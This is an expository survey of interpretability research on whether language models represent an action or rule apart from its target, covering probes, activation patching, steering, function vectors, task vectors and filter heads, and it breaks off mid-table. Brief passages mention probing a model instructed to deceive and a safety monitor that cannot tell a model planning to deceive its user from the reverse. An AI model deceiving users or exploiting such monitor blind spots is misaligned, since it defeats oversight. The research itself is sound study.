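# Whether language models represent an action or rule separately from its target

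## What it means to represent an action apart from its target

Most instructions to a language model combine an action with a target. The action is an operation, task, rule or response, and the target is the person, object, group or piece of input it applies to. In "delete the draft", the action is "delete" and the target is "the draft". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks such as language models, want to know whether a model represents the action and target separately or only in combination.

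The instructions "delete the draft and email the report" and "email the draft and delete the report" contain the same words, actions and targets, but pair the actions with different targets. A model that was given the first instruction and mixed up the pairings would send out the unfinished document and delete the finished one. Getting the pairings right involves two properties that are easy to confuse, though a network could have either without the other. Separateness means that the network has a representation of deleting that does not depend on what is being deleted. Binding means that the network records which action belongs to which target.

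### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) at each token's position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, which stands for the token alone, and every layer of the network reads it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

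$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and the other terms are the contributions of the two components in each layer. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless a component removes it.

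Each attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the position that receives information and a key vector at each position that might supply it. The better a key matches the query, as measured by their dot product, the more the head copies from that position. For example, a head's query at the word "draft" could match the key at "delete", and the head could then add information about deletion to the vector at "draft". Elhage and colleagues pointed out that where a head copies from is completely separable from what it copies. This is true of every transformer because of its architecture, but a particular model might still represent actions and their targets together.

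### Reading and changing activations

A model's activations are the vectors it computes on a given input. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from them. To test whether a model represents what should happen to the draft, a researcher could collect the activations at the word "draft" from many instructions, label each with the action to be taken on it, and fit a linear function that recovers the label.

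High probe accuracy shows that the information is present, but Barez and colleagues stress that the model may not use it, since later layers may never read it or the probe may have learned something that only correlates with the property. They also recommend a control task, which trains the probe on random labels to measure how much of its accuracy comes from its own capacity to memorise. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

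Information that a probe can read from a model's activations may have little effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model answered true-or-false questions under an instruction to deceive. They split the activations into many small features. Removing features that the probe weighted heavily and that the model's answer was also sensitive to flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split in Qwen3 14B, where a linear readout could often recover a relation between concepts, but the same directions only weakly affected the next word.

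Activation patching tests whether a model's internal activations cause its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running the model on a source prompt, saving its activations, and then running it on a destination prompt with one activation overwritten by the saved one to see how the output changes. Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so the result depends heavily on which prompts are chosen. The two instructions about the draft and the report use the same words, which rules out vocabulary as an explanation, but swapping the pairings also changes which verb comes first. A third version, "email the report and delete the draft", would help separate these two differences because it reverses the order and keeps the original pairings.

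The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from a run with the right behaviour into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. In Heimersheim and Nanda's logic-gate example, restoring A alone has no effect if the output needs both A and B, and breaking A alone has no effect if either is enough. A successful patch therefore identifies a sufficient handle on the behaviour, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) put it in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, but other routes may exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a failed patch does not prove that an activation is irrelevant, because the inserted value may be incompatible with its new surroundings.

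Patching one site at a time can also miss binding, because binding is an interaction between two things. Suppose an experimenter changes the activation at one site from $a_0$ to $a$, and in a separate run changes another site from $b_0$ to $b$. If the sites do not influence each other, any effect proportional to $(a-a_0)(b-b_0)$ is zero in both runs, and the experiment cannot detect it. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out the general case, in which the first site may feed the second. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, the interaction they looked for was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when they patched both sites at once. Missing the interaction may often matter little in practice, though finding that out requires patching both sites together. On a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, changing an upstream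 head altered the effect of a downstream head by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size.

Steering is a cruder method, in which the researcher adds a multiple of a vector $v$ to the activations and observes how the behaviour changes. This can show that $v$ controls the behaviour, but not that $v$ is the model's own representation of anything, because, as Joshi and colleagues note, the vector may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model does not normally take. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also describes vectors that work on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some inputs, and that transfer poorly when the prompt changes.

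A large enough push in almost any direction may change a model's behavior, so what a steering vector is compared with matters as much as its effect. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) compared their steering vectors with equally strong pushes along a random direction, a direction fitted to shuffled labels, and the direction of an entity absent from the sentence.

Ablation sets an activation to zero or to its average, or deletes only its component along one direction. If the behaviour collapses, either the model needed what the researcher removed or the removal did wider damage. If the behaviour survives, the conclusion is less clear, because other components of a transformer can compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when the head that normally does the job is disabled, and they cite an estimate that these backups restore about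 70% of the lost effect.

### Readable, editable, portable

"Separate" can mean at least three things, and evidence for a weak sense often passes for evidence of a strong one.

In the weakest sense, a model represents an action apart from its target if a probe can detect the action whatever the target. A probe trained to detect deletion in sentences about drafts and reports must also detect it in sentences about invoices, which were not in its training data. Otherwise it may have learned a list of particular action-target pairs. Dawlah and colleagues applied this test to agents and patients (the doer of an act and the one it is done to) by holding out every sentence about one pair of entities and testing the probe on those.

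A stronger demand is that the action be editable: an intervention can change it and leave the target alone. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, made this kind of demand exact for facts about entities. Their benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A researcher proposes that some part of the activation for "Paris" encodes its continent, and replaces that part with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The prompt "Paris is in the continent of" should now yield "Asia". The prompt "People in Paris speak" should still yield "French". The Cause score is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes to the new value, the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay as they were, and

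$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

The same test applies to instructions. For example, a researcher could patch the action part of "email the report" into "delete the draft". Cause measures whether the model now emails something, and Iso measures whether it still acts on the draft. If the model emails the report, the patch has moved both the action and its target, so the action could not be edited separately this way.

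On Llama2-7B, the best method that Huang and colleagues tested scored 60% on entities not seen in training and 66% on unfamiliar wordings, against about 40% for replacing the whole activation. An edit that did nothing would score 100% on Iso and 0% on Cause, for an average of 50%. The results for individual attributes are more informative than these averages. Language could be separated from continent, but none of the five supervised methods could separate country from language or latitude from longitude. For the country attribute, isolation rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so two properties may be entangled early in a network and separate later on. Some entanglement may also reflect the world, since a city that moved to another country might change its language. Actions and targets are probably linked in similar ways, since an action such as emailing is possible for a report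 but not for a bridge, so it would not be sensible to require a perfect score.

In the strongest sense, a model represents an action apart from its target if the representation is portable. A researcher could take a portable representation of deleting from a prompt about the draft, insert it into an unrelated prompt about an invoice, and see the model delete the invoice. Joshi and colleagues list this kind of transfer among the evidence that would show a steering vector to be a stable, reusable variable rather than just a way to change the model's behavior. An editable action need not be portable, because an edit may work only for the targets on which the researcher developed it.

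### How separate parts can lose their pairing

A model could meet all three standards and still delete the report when told to "delete the draft and email the report". Suppose "delete" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "email" is (0, 1, 0, 0), "draft" is (0, 0, 1, 0) and "report" is (0, 0, 0, 1). Adding up the vectors for that instruction gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does adding up the vectors for "delete the report and email the draft". A researcher could read each part from the total, and could subtract "email" and add "archive" without changing either document, but the total would not show which action applies to which document. Different vectors would not help, because a sum is the same in any order. Dawlah and colleagues call such a representation a bag of concepts. Their example is a safety monitor that could not tell a model planning to deceive its user from a user planning to deceive the model.

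Paul Smolensky proposed a remedy in 1990, the tensor product. Each pair consists of a role and a filler, and here the action can serve as the role and the target as the filler. Multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector gives a grid of numbers, and the grids for all the pairs then add up to one. Let "delete" be (1, 0) and "email" (0, 1), and let "draft" be (2, 1) and "report" (1, 3). The original instruction and the swapped one become

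$$\begin{bmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 3\end{bmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{bmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The first column holds whatever the model is to delete, and the second holds whatever it is to email. Multiplying the first grid by the vector for "delete" gives (2, 1), the draft, and multiplying the second grid by the same vector gives (1, 3), the report. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) presents this construction as a solution to the binding problem, which is how a network keeps track of what goes with what. Each role need not have its own column. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that the item in each role can be recovered exactly whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

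If an action and its target are bound by multiplication, a linear probe can recover what should be deleted, as in the multiplication above. It may fail to detect whether a given item is due for deletion regardless of what the item is, because the activations that indicate deletion differ from one target to the next. Dawlah and colleagues therefore added a quadratic probe, which can multiply activations together. So when a linear probe fails on new targets, the model may still represent the action in a form that the probe cannot read.

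Zhang and McCoy tested whether language models contain anything like these grids. They fitted tensor products to the activations at the full stop after sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with words as fillers and grammatical positions as roles. The fits captured over 60% of the variance in three language models, and over 90% in three models built to turn sentences into vectors. A separate code for every combination of word and position might fit the training sentences just as well, so the stronger evidence comes from an exploratory experiment in which they held out some combinations and the fit extended to them.

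A transformer can also keep pairs separate without a grid. Its residual stream has a vector at every position, so it can store "draft plus delete" at one position and "report plus email" at another without mixing up the pairs. Adding becomes ambiguous when a single position must hold both pairs, but attention can still link each action to its target when the model uses them. *Attention as Binding* (2025) treats keys as roles, values as fillers, and the attention weight as the strength of the link between them. The fillers blur together unless the keys are nearly perpendicular and each head concentrates on a few positions. A model might also put a matching tag, called a binding ID, on both members of a pair.

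### Four designs and what they predict

These possibilities suggest four internal designs for a model that follows instructions. The designs differ most clearly in how the model handles a new target, such as an invoice.

| Design | What the model holds | Prediction for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parts with binding | A representation of deleting, one of the draft, and a link between them | "Delete the invoice" works the first time, as long as the model can form the link |
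| Fused code | A single code for deleting-the-draft | The instruction fails, or the model falls back on the most similar pair from training |
| Stored verdict | A mark on the draft that means "to be deleted" | The invoice has no mark until the model has processed it under the rule; if a researcher patches it in from another prompt, its old mark comes along |
| Unscoped tag | A signal that deletion is in force, with no record of what it covers | The model may delete the invoice whether or not anyone asked |

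The fused code is the least plausible general scheme. Fifty actions and 10,000 targets would need 500,000 codes, one for each pair, while separate representations would need only 10,050 vectors and some way to link them. Zhang and McCoy make the same argument about words and grammatical positions, where the number of combinations seems unmanageable, yet language models handle them. A model could still use fused codes for a few very common pairs, and it would appear competent on those pairs until someone tested it on a rare pair.

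A stored verdict, such as a flag on each list item that matches a rule, saves work later because the model only has to find the flags. It works less well when the rule changes after the model has processed the items. If the user adds "actually, delete only the report", the draft still carries a flag from the earlier instruction, and the model has to overwrite or ignore it. Representing the action and target separately and binding them should leave no such flag, because the model can apply the new rule directly to the draft.

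The unscoped tag is harder to detect. It might record only that something has been removed, not what. A researcher could read such a tag for any target, and inserting it into a new prompt would make the model delete whatever was there. Separate parts with binding would give the same results, so showing that the tag is portable cannot distinguish the two designs when the prompt contains a single target. The difference appears when the prompt also contains something the model should leave alone.

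## How a task is carried apart from its input

Some of the best evidence that language models represent an action separately from its target comes from prompts that never name the action. Given "hot → cold, up → down, big →", a model will usually continue with "small". Here, the action is giving the opposite and the target is "big". The model has to infer the action from the examples and apply it to a word whose opposite isn't in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call a prompt with a handful of examples a few-shot prompt. If the model represents the action separately from "big", the same representation should also work on "fast" or "old".

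### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and several larger models. They began with a crude version, averaging GPT-J's residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts, then adding the average at layer 12 to a prompt with a single word and no examples. The model produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. Something in the average encoded the task, though the average would also have contained whatever else the prompts shared, such as their layout.

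To isolate the part that mattered, they turned to the attention heads that carry information from the examples to the last token. They ran the model on a set $P_t$ of few-shot prompts for a task $t$, keeping only prompts that it answered correctly, and averaged the output of each head $j$ in each layer $\ell$ at the last token:

$$\bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

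Next they shuffled the answers in the examples. This gives prompts such as "hot → down, up → cold, big →", which show no consistent task. On each shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose. They called this rise the causal indirect effect:

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

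Here $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y$. The procedure is activation patching, but with an average activation instead of a single saved one. A head scores highly if its average output on antonym prompts makes "small" more likely even when the examples are useless.

Averaging these scores over many prompts and tasks gave a ranking of the heads, and the researchers kept the top 10 of GPT-J's 448. Most of the 10 are in the early-middle layers, and they attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The function vector is the sum of their average outputs, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads:

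$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

The heads are the same for every task, and only their outputs differ. The researchers added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

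| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures count only test words the model got right with ten examples, so 57.5% means the vector recovered a little over half of what the examples achieved. On 34 further tasks with no examples, the vectors reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2. All these models are several generations old, but later studies have found similar vectors in newer ones.

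Function vectors meet the standard of portability. Each vector is averaged over many prompts, so it keeps little trace of any one input word, and the right answer depends on a new word that wasn't used to make the vector. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", adding the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the opposite of x from 0.3% to 67.7%.

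The same experiments raise doubts about whether a function vector's effect is limited to its target word. When the prompt was "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the vector made GPT-J give an antonym 52.7% of the time. The English-to-French vector sometimes made the model translate the whole sentence instead of only the target word. Todd and colleagues added the vector at every generated token in these tests, which may have contributed to the wider effect. Still, a function vector doesn't record which word it is for, so it may work as a tag with no specified target. The same doubt arises for refusal directions, vectors that make a model decline a request.

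Adding the vector in the late layers has little effect, so it does not seem to write the answer directly. Later layers must use it to do something to the input. The antonym vector also cannot be a fixed step from each word to its opposite. If adding $v$ to "hot" gave "cold", and adding $v$ to "cold" gave "hot", then $2v$ would be zero. Todd and colleagues compare the vector to a function reference in a computer program, which identifies the procedure to run without containing it.

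### Poland, then Warsaw

A simpler mechanism may be enough for some tasks. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used the logit lens to track a model's answer layer by layer. This method applies the model's final readout to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which shows the word the model would output if it stopped there. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, an example question about a capital city and then asked for the capital of Poland. The early layers gave nonsense, but the top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on.

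They call this argument-function processing, because the model first brings up the argument (Poland) and then applies the function (capital of). It appeared in models from 124 million to 176 billion parameters, with the switch coming roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In GPT-2 Medium, an MLP often made the switch by adding a vector $o$ to the residual stream:

$$x_{\text{Warsaw}} = x_{\text{Poland}} + o$$

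If $o$ means "capital of" for any country, it should also turn China into Beijing. To test this, the researchers took $o$ from a single prompt and inserted it in place of the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 while the model read a repeating string of the form "table mug free China". The string has nothing to do with capitals and leads the model to predict "China" next. With $o$ inserted, the correct capital's average rank rose from about 10th to 3rd, and it was the top answer for 21.3% of countries. A vector for capitalising words succeeded 53.5% of the time, and one for past tenses only 7.8%.

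These updates are therefore portable, but much less reliably than function vectors. The capital vector had no real effect on about 37% of countries, perhaps because the model had only weakly learned some of their capitals. In GPT-J, the capitalising vector worked well, but the other two had weaker effects. The mechanism appeared only for one-to-one relations. This makes sense because a relation such as country to official language has to send several countries to the same answer, and adding the same vector to two different points leaves them just as far apart.

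The pattern disappeared when the prompt already contained the answer. If the text said earlier that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, the "Poland" stage vanished and "Warsaw" appeared at layer 16. Merullo and colleagues confirmed the difference by deleting MLPs. They used two versions of a task about coloured objects, which differed by a single capital letter in the example answer. One version let the model copy "brown" from the prompt, while the other required it to change "brown" to "Brown". Deleting 24 MLPs from the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM cut accuracy by 17% on the copying version and by 73%, to 1%, on the other. So a correct answer alone does not show whether the model applied a function to an argument.

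### Swapping the language or the word

The experiments so far moved a task to a new input. A stricter test of editability would change the task and then the input, each time keeping the other fixed. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) did both for word translation in Llama 2 7B. The action was to translate into a certain language, and the target was a concept such as book or lemon. Each prompt gave five example translations and then a word to translate. In a source prompt, the model might have to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and in a destination prompt, the French word for "lemon" into Chinese.

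The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the source run into the destination run, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts. The result depended on the layer:

- Up to layer 11, the patch changed nothing, and the model answered with "lemon" in Chinese.
- From layer 12 to about layer 16, the model answered with "lemon" in Italian.
- In later layers, it answered with "book" in Italian.

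The last token apparently encodes the output language by layer 12 and the concept about four layers later. Patching the last token between those layers changes the output language from Chinese to Italian, but the model still gets the concept "lemon" from the French word. After layer 16, the last token contains both the language and the concept, so patching it transfers both.

Changing the concept alone required a patch at a different position. Dumas and colleagues replaced the activations at the French word for "lemon" with those from the German word for "book", at a chosen layer and every layer above it. When the patch started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with "book" in Chinese. Patches that started later did not change the concept, because the model had already copied it to the last token's position.

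These swaps would also be possible if the model represented "the German word for book" as a single unit and had a separate routine for each pair of languages. To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept across five prompts with different input and output languages. If concept and language were fused, averaging should have interfered with translation. Instead, the model translated the averaged concept better than one taken from a single prompt. Averaging over five prompts that all used the same pair of languages brought no improvement, so the gain came from combining languages. The averaging result held in several other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained to be multilingual.

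The researchers could therefore change either the language or the concept without changing the other. They also tested the concept in a different kind of task, by inserting its averaged representation into a prompt that asked for a definition. The model defined the concept about as well as when the prompt contained the word itself, or better.

The clean separation in time may be partly a feature of Llama 2. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the effect was weaker in the layers where a patch changed only the language, which suggests that these models process language and concept closer to simultaneously. Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work on factual recall found the reverse order. Merullo and colleagues also saw the input before the function, although the logit lens shows only words and could miss a task representation that does not correspond to any word. All the concepts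 Dumas and colleagues tested were simple, picturable things, and the concept behind a word like "Waldeinsamkeit", the German for a feeling of solitude in the woods, might be harder to separate from its language.

### The task or just the kind of answer

A function vector might only push the model towards a type of word. Todd and colleagues found some support for this when they used GPT-J's readout to convert the vectors directly into tokens. The vector for capital cities gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for past tenses gave "received", "changed" and "killed". Other vectors gave less literal results. The antonym vector gave words about reversal, such as "negate", and the English-to-French vector gave fragments with no clear meaning.

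They then built new vectors that matched only the top 100 words of each readout. If a function vector were just a list of likely answers, the new vectors should have worked as well as the originals. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms, but only from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals, so making capital cities more likely as answers accounts for much of that vector's success. The model can already match countries to their capitals, and may need only a signal that the answer should be a capital.

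*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces these two jobs to different attention heads. Yang, Cho and Inoue worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and mostly with classification tasks, such as labelling a film review "positive" or "negative". Some heads, which they call task recognition heads, raise all the candidate labels together. Others, the task learning heads, favour the correct label over the rest, and they pay more attention to the input. To find the first group, the researchers measured how much of a head's output $a$ lies in the space spanned by the label vectors $W_Y$:

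$$\text{score}_{\text{recognition}} = \lVert \text{Proj}_{W_Y}\, a \rVert$$

For the second, they measured how strongly the head's output favours the correct label over the others, and divided that by the recognition score. They argue that a model given no examples fails mainly because nothing points it towards the set of labels, and that task vectors made from recognition heads work by pointing it there. If they are right, much of what transfers is the kind of answer, and other parts of the model connect it to the input.

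That machinery may be too weak in a small model. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) extracted a capital-city vector from GPT-2 small and added it to prompts with no examples. The model named a capital on all 120 test questions but almost never the right one, so the vector carried a category of answers to the new prompts.

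They found the vector by a different route from Todd and colleagues, without testing which heads help with the task. First they estimated each head's mean field, which is the output to expect from it given its average attention over a large body of text. Then they took few-shot prompts ending in a colon and calculated how far each head departed from its usual behaviour at a colon:

$$r^{\ell h} = \mathbb{E}_{X}\!\left[z_{:,X}^{\ell h}\right] - \hat{z}_{:}^{\ell h}$$

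Here $z_{:,X}^{\ell h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ at the final colon of prompt $X$, and $\hat{z}_{:}^{\ell h}$ is the mean-field prediction. The vector is the sum of the differences between the output and the prediction, taken over the heads where those differences are largest. Computing it takes one run per prompt and needs no shuffled examples.

In Gemma-2-2B, the two methods agreed on only two or three heads out of ten, and which did better depended on the task. For antonyms, the causal method's heads and vector gave 57% accuracy, and the mean-field method's gave 76%. For capitals, the causal method's gave 91% and the mean-field method's gave 1%. The best antonym result, 82%, came from choosing heads by causal effect and building vectors from those heads' departures, as in the mean-field method. In GPT-J, the methods shared four to seven heads and performed about equally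 well.

If largely different sets of heads yield working antonym vectors, a function vector is better understood as one sufficient way to trigger the task, and neither set of heads is likely to be the one place where the model stores it.

### Adding tasks together

Portable parts would be more useful if they could be combined. Todd and colleagues tried this with tasks on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item, and giving the capital of the first item, and combined them into a task they had not extracted:

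$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

If choosing an item and transforming it are separate parts of the task, the sum should make the model answer "Paris". With the sum, GPT-J answered correctly for 60% of lists, compared with 15% with a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task and 32% with ten examples in the prompt. The sum did badly on other combinations, scoring 7% for the antonym of the last item, against 25% with examples, and 6% for its French translation, against 45%. Choosing and transforming are therefore separate enough to recombine only for some tasks. The choosing may depend on other components, such as filter heads, which test the items in a list against a rule.

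Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a reason for such limits. They studied task vectors, which Hendel, Geva and Globerson introduced in 2023 and which are closely related to function vectors. A task vector is the whole residual stream at the last token of a few-shot prompt, and it replaces the activation in the new prompt instead of being added to it. Dong and colleagues conjecture that it acts like a single example that blends all the examples in the original prompt.

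They worked out the consequences in a simplified transformer that represents a task as a matrix $W$, which turns an input $x$ into an answer $y = Wx$. A single blended example can produce only a matrix of rank one, whose outputs all lie along one line. That causes trouble when the task runs in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter, where "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". The matrix must then satisfy both $y = Wx$ and $x = Wy$. Since both outputs lie on the same line, $x = cy$ for some number $c$. Substituting gives

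$$y = Wx = cWy = cx = c^2y,$$

so $c$ must be 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can copy its input or reverse its sign, but it cannot perform any other two-way task.

Llama-7B showed nearly the same pattern. With a task vector in place of examples, its accuracy was 91% for changing letters to upper case and 99% for changing them to lower case. Accuracy fell to 55% when the task was to switch a letter's case, although the model scored 100% with examples in the prompt. With the vector, it usually produced the right letter but chose the case almost at random. The two exceptions were both consistent with the algebra. Accuracy was 98% for copying and 73% for antonyms, where opposites may behave roughly like a change of sign.

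The proof covers only the simplified transformer, and the agreement with Llama-7B is indirect evidence that real models work the same way. But the failure matters for instructions in which the target determines the action, such as "Delete drafts and email reports." A model could follow this instruction from the prompt, but a single vector taken from that prompt might transfer the two actions without the condition that determines which one applies.

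### When the task is present

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that only a readable representation of the task persists after a model has seen several examples. They gave Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, prompts that alternated between "Q:" and "A:". Once the model had read one full example, a linear probe could identify which of 14 tasks it was doing from almost any of the formatting tokens. Differences in vocabulary between tasks may have helped the probe, but it remained accurate on tasks that shared a vocabulary.

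Patching activations from the colon after "A", just before the answer, into a prompt with no examples made the model perform the task. For most tasks, patching activations from the other formatting tokens into the same place in the new prompt had almost no effect. So although the task could be read from activations throughout the prompt, it could be transferred mainly from the point where the model was about to use it. Qwen3 models behaved similarly, with some partial exceptions. A researcher who patched only at one of the other tokens could conclude that the model had no representation of the task.

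Li and colleagues also tested prompts that combined different tasks, such as giving the antonym of one word and then applying another task to the next. The vector from the colon transferred only the first task. Representations of the later tasks formed at the commas between answers, although patching the commas alone did not fully restore those tasks. The antonym vector from a combined prompt was similar to the vector for antonyms alone but distinguishable from it, so the surrounding tasks affected it somewhat. If written instructions work like these examples, a model told to "delete the draft and email the report" may have no portable representation of emailing until it has deleted the draft.

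Two tasks, counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words, hardly transferred. The models got better at both as they saw more examples, but even with 32 examples the vector recovered less than half of their accuracy. Counting requires the model to keep track of several items, and a vector from one token and one layer may not capture this.

### Finding what "not" applies to

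Negation is a natural place to look for an action represented separately from its target, since "not" can act on part of any sentence. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, asked whether models represent negation systematically. Someone who understands "the cat didn't chase the dog" should also understand "the dog didn't chase the cat", because both have the same parts. A model could pass tests of this kind by relying on familiar phrases, so Yanaka and Yamamoto looked for a representation of negation that carries over between sentences, as well as correct answers.

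They divided the problem into finding the negation word and finding its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope of "not" is "call customer service often". They extracted function vectors and task vectors from ten-example prompts and inserted them into prompts that contained only a new sentence. They counted only sentences that the model got right when given examples. For finding the negation word, accuracy with the vectors was about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. For finding the scope, it was between 0% and 50%, depending on the model and the form of the answer.

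The success on negation words is weak evidence of systematic understanding. The only negation words in the sentences were "not", "no" and "n't", and a simple baseline found the word 64.7% of the time, slightly more often than either model did with ten examples. The failure on scope is more informative, because Qwen3-4B could often do the task. With examples, it got 76.0% right when it had to write out the words and 69.8% when it had to bracket them, but a single vector transferred only part of this ability.

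Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the vectors may have had little effect partly because the answers were several words long. But the vectors also had little effect in GPT-J when the answer was only the last word of the scope, so answer length cannot be the whole explanation. Finding the scope means working out how "not" relates to the rest of a particular sentence. As with counting, the model may do this across several tokens and layers. If so, a vector inserted at the last token would come after the model should have done much of that work.

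## How a rule is applied to items in a list

To follow an instruction such as "delete the drafts", a model must work out which files are drafts, so it needs a rule for identifying them as well as an action. If the model represents that rule separately from the list, the rule should work on any other list.

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied the simple case of finding the fruit in a list, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A typical prompt listed a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, followed by a request for the fruit and then "Answer:". They compared the task to the filter function in programming, which takes a collection and a predicate (a test that each item passes or fails).

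### The rule in the query, the items in the keys

An attention head's output at position $t$ is a weighted sum of what it copies from that position and the ones before it:

$$a_t = \sum_{i \le t} \text{Attn}(q_t, K)_i \, h_i W_{OV}, \qquad \text{Attn}(q_t, K) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_t K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from it. The query is $q_t = h_t W_Q$, the rows of $K$ are the keys $h_i W_K$, and $d$ is the length of each query and key. The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

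The sum stops at $t$ because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones in these models. If the list comes before the question, the keys at "bus" and "peach" cannot contain any information about the question. The information about the question that directs a head to the peach must therefore be in the head's query at the end of the prompt.

To find out what the query contains, the researchers patched it from one prompt into another. The source prompt listed a cherry, a knife, pants and an ambulance, and asked for the fruit. The destination prompt listed a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone, and asked for the vehicle. Certain heads in the middle layers normally attend from the last token of the destination prompt to "scooter". When the researchers replaced such a head's query with the one from the source prompt, it attended to "peach" instead, although the prompt still asked for a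 vehicle.

Patching one head was often not enough to change the model's answer, because other heads still applied the original rule. The researchers therefore searched for a group of heads to patch together. They gave each head $j$ in layer $\ell$ a switch $m^{\ell j}$, equal to 0 or 1, and set its query to

$$q^{\ell j} \leftarrow m^{\ell j} q_{\text{src}}^{\ell j} + (1 - m^{\ell j})\, q_{\text{dest}}^{\ell j}.$$

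They trained the switches to make the model prefer the peach to the other items while patching as few heads as possible. The training selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total, which they call filter heads.

Their causality score is the share of test prompts on which the patched model ranks the item that fits the source rule above the other items in the destination list. They chose the heads using rules about types of object, then tested the same heads on other kinds of rule. The table also gives scores for Gemma-27B, on which they repeated the procedure, and for Llama prompts that began with a reminder such as "Recall the nationality of these people".

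| What the rule is about | Llama-70B | Llama-70B with reminder | Gemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 | – | 0.824 |
| Person's profession | 0.836 | – | 0.770 |
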